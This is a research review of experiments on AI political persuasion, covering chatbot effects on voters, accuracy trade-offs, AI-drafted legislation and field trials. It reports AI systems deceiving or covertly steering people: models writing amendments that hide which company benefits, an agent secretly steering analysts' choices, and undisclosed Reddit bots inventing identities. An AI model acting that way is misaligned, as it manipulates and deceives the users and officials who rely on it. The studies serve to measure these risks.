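| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | +1.6 |
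| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | +2.3 |
| The same software, added to commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | +0.4 |

Model size matters less than the table might suggest, because tenfold increases in computing power are expensive. The most advanced models in the study had an effect of about 10.6 points. If the trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would reach roughly 14. The trend is clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Size had no reliable effect among the commercial models. Grok 3, probably the largest model in the study, moved people by 9.1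 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8.

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the gap between them came from post-training, the stage after the original training in which developers shape how a model behaves. OpenAI does not publish the details of its post-training. A developer could therefore make its assistant more persuasive, perhaps without meaning to, and keep the same product name.

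The researchers also tried their own post-training. In one method, they trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this produced no clear gain. In the other, they used more than 56,000 conversations to train a separate reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

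This second method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time. A group with modest computing resources could therefore build a similarly persuasive model without facing OpenAI's safeguards. The group would still need conversations to train the reward model, and the researchers had to pay people to produce theirs.

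Personal data made surprisingly little difference, given the attention "microtargeting" has received since Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed to have used it in 2016. The researchers gave the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions details such as age, gender and party. They also trained models on such data. No version increased the persuasive effect by more than a point. Personal data can help only if different people respond to different arguments, and on most of these issues the same arguments seem to have worked on nearly everyone.

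In each conversation, the researchers told the AI to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experiences, both did worse than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. These results reflect how well 2025 models carried out each technique, and a skilled human might do better with some of them.

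### Speed and the number of claims

The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length. Without these limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write.

The slower AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI beat the slower one by 4.2 points.

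The restriction should not have affected any skill the models had at choosing arguments or responding to an individual, but it kept them from delivering a lot of material quickly. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human-like.

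This suggests that information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation, causes much of the effect. Evidence from the earlier British experiments also supports this. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Differences in claim count accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models.

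Most of this evidence is correlational, however. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, but a strategy that adds facts may also change a conversation's tone, structure and length. The speed test comes closest to a direct experiment, but it changed the messages' length, speed and number of claims together. Long replies that arrive instantly may also persuade partly because they leave the reader less time to think of objections.

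Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to a little under 5. The slower AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Diminishing returns can't fully explain this tie, because going from 12 claims to 37, a slightly larger proportional increase than going from just under 5 to 12, came with another 4.2 points. The debaters' individual claims were probably more persuasive, or the debaters did something useful that a count of claims doesn't measure.

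Hackenburg and colleagues consider three reasons why a larger number of claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. The data do not show which explanation is right, but the answer affects how to judge the practice. Someone who changes her mind because she finds one good reason among 37 claims has been persuaded in the ordinary sense, but if she gives in because she can't check them all, that is closer to manipulation, since she has not really judged the claims.

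Chen and colleagues found less evidence that using facts makes a model more persuasive. They reused the British experiments' exact instruction to provide information, and overall it worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models much less so. GPT-5 shifted 20.4% of people with the plain instruction, the best result of any version in that experiment, but only 11.0% with the information instruction. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the August experiment.

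To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten features. Named sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable association with how far participants moved. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, while rebutting the participant had a strong negative one. Neither association is necessarily causal, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call when the person is already persuaded and rebut when the person is resisting.

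The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were on a scale from 1 to 5, while the British researchers counted every checkable statement. A chatbot can make 30 such statements without naming a source. Newer models may also supply plenty of facts when told only to persuade, so that an instruction to add more gains little and displaces whatever else was persuading people. Still, telling a model to use facts does not work reliably for every model. The later contest with human experts can't settle the matter, because its AI had the information instruction in all three attitude experiments.

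Lin and colleagues tested whether facts matter by forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues object that this rule might make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case a drop in persuasion would not measure the value of facts alone.

If speed and volume explain the AI's lead, the lead should depend heavily on the medium. Voters who reply to a campaign text message are unlikely to want 294-word responses. When its messages were closer to the usual length of a text, the AI in these experiments was about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater. A campaign could still find that useful, because it can't hire thousands of champion debaters to text voters on the same evening.

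### Persuasion and accuracy

A chatbot that makes more claims can also make more false ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and high-quality evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops.

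The researchers found the same pattern when they changed the training instead of the instructions. OpenAI's later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was more than 12 percentage points lower. Software that selected the most persuasive replies made the open models slightly less accurate. Newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

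The researchers also estimated what would happen if a sponsor combined the most effective model, training, instructions and personal data. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average version. A participant would therefore hear about seven false claims instead of one, and about eleven more true ones.

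The evidence suggests that the false claims were mostly a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims in a conversation, more false claims were not associated with a larger effect. A model pushed to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones and start producing false ones.

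In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A sponsor therefore has no need to tell the AI to lie, but these results also give it no incentive to check what the AI says. The loss of accuracy is avoidable, since some of the newer models in that contest were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

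In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those that promoted left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model tested. All the chatbots were told to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge may be uneven, so that a model starts making errors sooner when it argues for one side than for the other. Two campaigns that bought the same product and told it to stay factual could therefore spread different amounts of misinformation.

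None of these scores would detect a misleading omission. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, raises the risk of such omissions in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Fact-checkers would also have to judge which omissions mattered, and people on opposite sides of an issue would often disagree about that.

### How much remains after months

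Part of the effect outlasts the conversation. In the US election experiment, about a third of it remained a month later. In the British experiments with 19 models, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their three attitude experiments the same questions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Of about 4,000 people, 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

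Most of the change faded for both, and the AI's lead shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to the AI gave about as much as those who had talked to a canvasser, and neither group gave detectably more than the comparison group.

The part of the effect that lasted is still evidence against a common objection, that people in such experiments only give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who was being polite to a chatbot in November would have little reason to keep it up the following September. The lasting effect is also evidence against the idea that many rapid claims produce only shallow agreement. Psychologists have found that views people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect shrank by no larger a proportion than the human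 persuaders' did.

The timing of the conversation would matter a lot in an election. A chat in the last days of a campaign might still have most of its effect on election day, while a chat the previous winter would have little. A campaign could try to make up for the decay by talking to the same people repeatedly. Experiments that tested a single conversation on each issue don't show whether the effects would add up or people would tire of the chatbot and stop listening.

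### Paid attention and a single persuader

Nearly all of these participants had signed up to do surveys for money. They spent nine to fourteen minutes on a political argument, often about an issue they had not chosen. The people who stayed beyond the paid minimum in the British experiments chose to continue a conversation they had been paid to start, so we can't tell from them how many people would start one without payment. The response rate in Wisconsin was below 1%. At that rate, a chatbot that moves the people it talks to by an average of 10 points would move the average recipient of a campaign's text message by less than a tenth of a point, even if those who replied were as easy to persuade as survey participants.

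People who avoid political discussions may also respond differently from those who opt in. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 groups defined by characteristics such as age and politics, but everyone in these groups had agreed to take part.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have lowered the measured effect by putting people on their guard, or raised it by making them more attentive and cooperative than they would be at home. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human or ask them to guess. Many must have suspected an AI, since it could produce 294 words in under a second. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about people who believe they are talking to a neighbour, or who ask an assistant a neutral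 question and don't expect it to take a side.

The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a doctor or a local councillor starts with trust that neither the debaters nor the AI had, and might persuade with far fewer claims. Each conversation also had only one persuader, who argued one side, whereas a voter in a contested election hears from both sides. If two campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voter, their effects might largely cancel out, or the chatbot she talked to last might have more influence. Testing this would require an experiment that exposes the same people to both chatbots.

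## Experiments and records: AI, legislators and their staff

Researchers know far less about AI's effect on lawmakers than about its effect on voters, partly because there are so few lawmakers to study. Suppose all 100 US senators joined an experiment, with 50 in each group, and their attitudes had a standard deviation of 20 points. If researchers questioned them only once, after the conversation, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate. Researchers could easily miss an effect of 5 points.

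In practice, very few lawmakers would agree to take part. They are busy, and the small payments that attract survey participants mean little to them. Researchers can instead test lawmakers without their knowledge, for example by writing to them as invented constituents. This is controversial because it deceives officials and takes up time that their offices could spend on real constituents. But an office that knew about the test would probably read its mail more carefully than usual, which would distort the result.

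### Letters from invented constituents

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested AI-written emails on state legislators in 2020 and describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, or four to five each. Students first wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model released more than two years before ChatGPT, and had it write new ones. Software then alternated between sending human-written and AI-written emails.

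Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators replied to emails written by AI and by students, assuming that a busy office wouldn't answer an obviously robotic message. The AI's emails got replies about 2 percentage points less often. There was almost no difference on gun control and health care, and the AI's emails did slightly better on education, though this could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they did about 4 points worse.

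A reply shows only that an office thought an email worth answering. Replying didn't require a legislator to change position, and an office that sends everyone a standard reply would answer a clumsy fake as readily as a good one. The students' emails didn't come from real constituents either, so the experiment could not show whether offices can tell a real constituent from an invented one.

Some legislators noticed mistakes. One email came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such mistakes and for letters with no specific details about the district. This advice is much less useful now, because current models make far fewer of these mistakes and can easily add local details.

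The 2-point gap is therefore a result about an early model. A current model would probably do better, but offices may have become more suspicious since ChatGPT made AI-written letters common. There is no known replication with a newer model.

If offices do become more suspicious, real constituents could lose influence. Kreps and Kriner point out that politicians have used letters to judge how much people care about an issue, because writing one takes effort. Once a sponsor can produce thousands of different letters at almost no cost, legislators have reason to discount all of them. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings, although many state legislators don't have the money for polls.

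### Amendments that hide who benefits

A sponsor could also try to slip a favourable amendment past legislators, as Schneier and Sanders feared. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025) tested one part of this idea, whether a model can write an amendment that helps a particular company without revealing which one. An earlier version, *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (2024), gives detailed results for six open models.

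The researchers matched each of 936 bills from the US Congress with between 4 and 12 companies in a relevant business, making 4,439 bill-company pairs. For each pair, they told a model to propose amendments that would benefit the company and to hide that purpose. A second copy of the same model then read the amendments and descriptions of all the companies matched with that bill, and chose the company most likely to gain. If it chose correctly, the first copy revised its amendments, up to twice.

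| Model | Company identified, first draft | Company identified, after revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 44.9% | 31.2% |
| Mixtral 47B | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| Yi 34B | 55.6% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 61.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 83.6% | 41.3% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Random guessing would have found the right company about 21% of the time (936/4,439). After the revisions, the Mistral and Mixtral models did little or no better than that. The largest model, Qwen 72B, was still right about twice as often as a random guess, but its success rate had halved.

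A stronger checker helped in some cases. Qwen 72B found the right company 70.9% of the time when checking the revised amendments of the smaller Qwen 7B, compared with 31.2% when Qwen 7B checked its own. But on Mixtral's revised amendments, Qwen 72B was right only 27.2% of the time.

Hiding the beneficiary made the amendments somewhat less useful to it. Dogra and colleagues used a model to judge whether each amendment would deliver the intended benefit, and for Qwen 72B the share that passed fell from 96.1% to 83.5%. Ten human evaluators gave similar scores on 100 of these cases and considered about 83% of the planned benefits substantial.

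The evaluators checked the quality of the amendments, but nobody tested whether a person could spot the beneficiary. A legislative aide would have a harder task than the checking model, because she would have no list of suspects and usually no warning that anyone was hiding something. But she could ask who had proposed the amendment, and a competitor of the company might complain. The models are also old, and newer ones are much better at both drafting and checking, so these percentages are a poor guide to what would happen now.

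The experiment shows what a model can do for a sponsor who wants to conceal a benefit to a company. In a test on a tenth of the data, removing the instruction to conceal the benefit from Qwen 14B's prompt raised the rate at which the checker found the right company from 62% to 78%. An amendment that helps one company is also not necessarily bad policy. One in the study encouraged schools to buy local food, which would help a retailer with many local suppliers but might also help farmers and children.

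The 2024 version also notes that some of the states whose bills had the largest drops in identification have less professional legislatures. But all the bills came from the US Congress, so this is weak evidence about whether state legislatures are easier to deceive.

### Officials as research subjects

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 had a chatbot try to change the political views of legislators, their aides or civil servants. The nearest experiments measured other things. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), for example, tested whether AI helped a public body's staff with document and data tasks. The organisers mostly let volunteers choose their task, because they feared that people would otherwise drop out. Many data specialists chose the data task, which may be why even participants without AI scored well on it. An experiment on persuasion would have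 the same problem of self-selection if the officials most interested in AI were the ones who volunteered.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) examines automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets took a scenario-based survey in May 2025, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 702 similar members of the public. Automation bias also matters in legislatures, although an aide with a party line to follow and colleagues to consult is in a very different position from a cadet following a computer's advice in a military scenario.

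*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, comes closer to the subject. It focuses on government officials in Germany and Switzerland, but its small experiments tested chatbots, not the officials. AlgorithmWatch concedes that public material gives it only a limited view of how governments use chatbots.

### How lawmakers and aides use chatbots

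Most of what is known about lawmakers' use of AI comes from surveys and journalism. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by Penta Group, a consultancy, of 2,060 US policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Of these, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use it at least once a day, most often for background research or writing and editing.

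These answers show how many policymakers think AI informs their views, but not whether it has moved them in a particular direction. People may also fail to notice its influence. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% versus 57%), so if the popular assistants lean one way, that lean would reach a larger share of Republican offices than Democratic ones.

*A State of the Art Welcome* cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which the share of state legislative staff who use AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. The number of legislatures with a formal AI policy didn't change. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a multi-country survey of public-sector workers, finds that they mostly start using ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on their own initiative rather than through their employer. So an investigator who wanted to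 know what a chatbot had told an official might have to ask for records from a personal account.

Background research can influence a legislator before she has formed a view. The journalist Katie McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* contains an unusually clear account of an AI's answer leading to a bill. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue that she had used chatbots to see how other states protect the data they hold, and had learned from them of a law called the State Information Practices Act. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's version. Nothing in the account suggests that the answer was slanted, and Priestley says she always runs her proposals by another person. But a slanted answer could have led by the same steps to a different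 bill, or to none.

One Republican congressional aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions for them, according to a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Witnesses largely determine which arguments a committee hears, and a list of suggested witnesses or questions could look reasonable and still favour one side. If a model is more likely to suggest experts whose names appear often in its training text, a sponsor who pays for many publications could improve its own experts' chances of an invitation. The effect of a missing question is harder to trace, because if a committee never asks about a programme's cost, there is no record of why it didn't.

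The same aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Here the AI can influence the law without persuading anyone, since the aide may accept its wording because it looks right. Priestley also worries that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and legislators often consult them to build a case for something they already want to pass. A chatbot that agreed with them would make legislators more confident without changing their positions, and surveys that record only positions would miss the effect.

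House guidance forbids staff from using AI to finalise legislation and from entering constituents' information into a chatbot. But most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post for the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined someone for breaking them. Some offices have set stricter rules of their own. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff, for example, must take AI training, may not use AI to produce final speeches, and face unannounced checks.

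### Faulty drafts and the lawyers who correct them

Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text and correct drafts that come from elsewhere. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reports that many AI-written proposals now arrive full of errors. It draws on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. One person who has advised the office said fixing such drafts takes its lawyers longer than writing the bills from scratch. Gizmodo notes that one staffer considered groups outside Congress, which ask Claude or ChatGPT for legislative text, a big part of the problem.

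The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes several kinds of error in these bills. A former head of the office said that AI has trouble determining whether a bill needs a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A draft may also cite the wrong section of existing law, or define "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

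The definition alone is not evidence of intent. A sponsor might have written it on purpose to keep those places out of the programme, but many laws cover only the 50 states, so a model could also have copied the wording from its training text. Investigators would have a better case if many drafts from the same source contained errors that all helped the same group, but they would still need to rule out a tendency of the model to make such errors. *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, does not claim that anyone meant to mislead. The entry, whose text is itself AI-generated, classes the drafts as an incident because they disrupted legislative work and created legal risks.

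Innocent errors can still make deliberate influence easier, because lawyers who spend their day correcting references have less time to ask who gains from a clause. The Next Web reports that the office has also hired many new lawyers, so average experience has fallen by 22% since the Congress of 2019–2020, and 58% of the lawyers have served for less than ten years.

It isn't clear how much extra work AI has caused. Requests to the office rose by 5.7% in the first 13 months of the current Congress, from 21,979 in the same period of the previous Congress to 23,239. Politico cited a 72% rise, from 3,271 to 5,623, but that covers only the first 60 days. In the following 11 months, the office received about 6% fewer requests than it had two years earlier. AI may have made each request slower to handle, but these figures don't show a lasting surge in requests, and they don't count AI-written drafts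 separately.

Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber. Partly AI-written bills could have gone unnoticed, because staff who use AI tend not to talk about it. The office has software that shows exactly how a bill would change existing law and reports an error when the result is uncertain. This would help a reader notice that one word had replaced another in a tax rule, but she would still have to work out which company benefits.

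### Drafting software and a law in Arizona

Some companies sell AI tools for writing laws and regulations. McQue describes software from Vulcan Technologies that searches laws, regulations and court decisions and proposes new text with citations. Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use it as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. McQue's article also links Vulcan to the US Department of Education and a South Carolina political group, but a comment below the article, signed by Vulcan's chief executive, denies that the company works with either. FiscalNote sells a tool that helps draft legislation and predicts what will happen to bills, and says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government.

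A vendor can influence a draft by choosing which laws the software searches and which examples it offers first. In Virginia the aim of cutting regulation was public, so critics could check whether the software was too quick to recommend a cut. They would find it much harder to notice a tool that routinely suggested the definition an industry preferred. Lobbyists could also write text with general chatbots and hand it directly to a committee chair. Priestley feared such text could pass without a lawyer reviewing it, although she knew of no case.

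A chatbot's wording became law in Arizona. In 2024, State Representative Alexander Kolodin introduced a bill to let candidates seek court orders over deepfakes, which are realistic digital impersonations. KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* reports that he asked ChatGPT to write the definition of a deepfake and that several lawyers reviewed it. Governor Katie Hobbs did not know that AI had written any part of the bill when she signed it, according to her spokesperson.

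Kolodin spoke openly about using ChatGPT, but other legislators may have used it without saying so. Bill Kramer, who tracked AI legislation for the government-relations company MultiState, told KJZZ that most AI-written bills so far had been a "gimmick" to attract publicity, but he thought AI was probably already commonly used to write legislation. Two years later, a congressional staffer told Politico that using AI for legislation still felt taboo, so some cases have probably never become public.

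The definition decides which videos the law covers, so a slightly narrower one could exempt a whole type of software. But Kolodin had already chosen the subject, and there is no evidence that ChatGPT's wording favoured anyone. To learn whether that wording changed what the law does, someone would have to compare it with the definition the legislature's own lawyers would have written.

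## Field evidence: what happens outside the survey experiment

An AI assistant that quietly argued for a political position during eight weeks of everyday use barely changed its users' views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports this result from a field experiment with 3,160 people. The researchers published their plan in advance (preregistration), so they could not quietly choose a more flattering analysis afterwards.

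The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This is stealth persuasion, in which an assistant argues for a position during ordinary use without disclosing it. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

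| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the stealthy chatbot moved people by less than 1 point and the open conversation moved them by 9. The open conversation worked about as well as those in the survey experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

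The effect of stealth persuasion may well be zero. With about 1,050 people in each group, comparing only final attitudes would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow the interval, but probably not enough to distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero with much confidence. The data do rule out an effect as large as 0.36.

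The average covers everyone who had the stealthy chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If only one user in ten raised it, those users would have moved by about 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as people who had the open conversation. If every user raised it many times, the same average would mean that the arguments hardly worked. A developer would have gained little in either case. But if the average was small because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, stealth persuasion might work better in the week before a referendum, when many users ask about the same issue. The open conversation may also have benefited from coming last, because some of the effect of the earlier stealthy arguments could have faded.

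Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that apply a laboratory effect to a whole electorate, but even a small effect could matter if an assistant has a very large audience. If the true effect were one percentage point, an assistant with 10 million users could change 100,000 answers to a policy question. However, the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each user believed. A developer that favoured one side could win over only the users who disagreed with it, which would halve the gain to 50,000 if users were evenly split.

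The experiment covered one economic policy, on which many people may already have had settled views. In the survey experiments, chatbots had much more effect on a ballot question about psychedelics than on a choice between two famous candidates. People who rely on an assistant for years may also come to trust it more than they did after eight weeks, or learn to recognise its slant.

Commercial assistants can also decline to take a side. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races send the same election questions through their own accounts. When users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT named a better match in only 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, the researchers had 167 users ask the questions again in the past tense, and ChatGPT named a better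 match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%). CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) presents these figures as preliminary.

ChatGPT's sources also changed. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official voting-information source OpenAI had built into the product, and afterwards none did. This suggests that OpenAI had special arrangements for the campaign period and then removed them, although the change of tense may also have affected the answers. How much political advice an assistant gives therefore depends partly on decisions its developer can reverse within days.

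### Advice on unfamiliar questions

People may be much easier to influence when they need an answer and have no firm view. Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task to do with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The analysts had to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme made farms more productive, and whether to extend it to every member.

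This involved four choices: how to measure productivity, how to compare results, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each had two defensible options, and the choice between them affected the final estimate. A coin toss determined which option the agent favoured, and the researchers did not tell the analysts this. They instructed the agent to argue persuasively for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence supported the other one.

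The analysts agreed with the coin toss 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had no influence. Agreement was lowest on which farms to include (81%) and highest on how to measure productivity (92%). Analysts who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the opposite, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

Seventy-seven percent of them used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, but only 15% said so outright. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, and the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

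The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. With only about 25 analysts on each side, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that by this stage the analysts had calculated results and could compare them with a fixed threshold. But the agent's earlier advice may have affected those results.

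These findings are compatible with Kalla's. His participants already had views on the policy and did not need to revise them. The analysts, however, had to choose a method before they could finish their work, and the agent was there to advise them each time. To measure the influence of the agent's preferences, the researchers also made them stronger than usual, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

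An aide evaluating a spending programme is more like the analysts. She may hold firm views about the programme but none about which comparison group or outcome measure to use. The lobbyist in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model uses those same choices to design an honest study in his own favour. Nobody has run the analysts' experiment with legislative staff, who may also face pressure from their party to reach a particular conclusion.

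### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies. Another language model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies came from general-purpose models and some from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that had earned deltas. To personalise replies, other models guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. At least some accounts had instructions to disregard ethical concerns.

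The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' draft paper was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. By Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, the backlash stopped only the paper's publication, although many writers say it halted the experiment.

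Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them, posted by 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience. It cited personal experience as a source of authority in 65% and outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75%. In some way, 93% of the comments disagreed with the user, and 73% also conceded something or expressed partial agreement. Compared with human comments on the forum, the AI's were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources and less on experience.

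An AI has no profession or childhood, so its claims to have them were lies. If such a claim changed someone's mind, that was manipulation, even if the rest of the argument was sound. It was also covert influence, because users did not know they were in an experiment or talking to an AI.

Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*, reports that the AI's comments outperformed humans at changing minds. The experiment is weak evidence for this. People who post on this forum have asked others to change their minds, so they may be easier to persuade than most voters. A delta records what someone was willing to say in public, perhaps out of politeness, and does not show whether the change lasted. Human commenters are also not an equivalent comparison group, because they choose which posts to answer and do not write 16 drafts.

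Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account, and the accounts posted an average of about 46 comments each. These totals cannot show which tactics worked, because the released data do not link comments to a particular model or version of the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed's percentages measure how often the AI used a tactic, not whether it persuaded anyone. The experiment does show that a small team could run dozens of undisclosed AI accounts for four months in a forum devoted to careful argument.

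### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns cannot count on voters to start an argument the way Reddit users do. In 2024, Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried AI phone calls. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* reports that the system made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, but that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer. Text messages are less intrusive, and by 2026 they had become the main way for campaigns to have an AI converse with voters.

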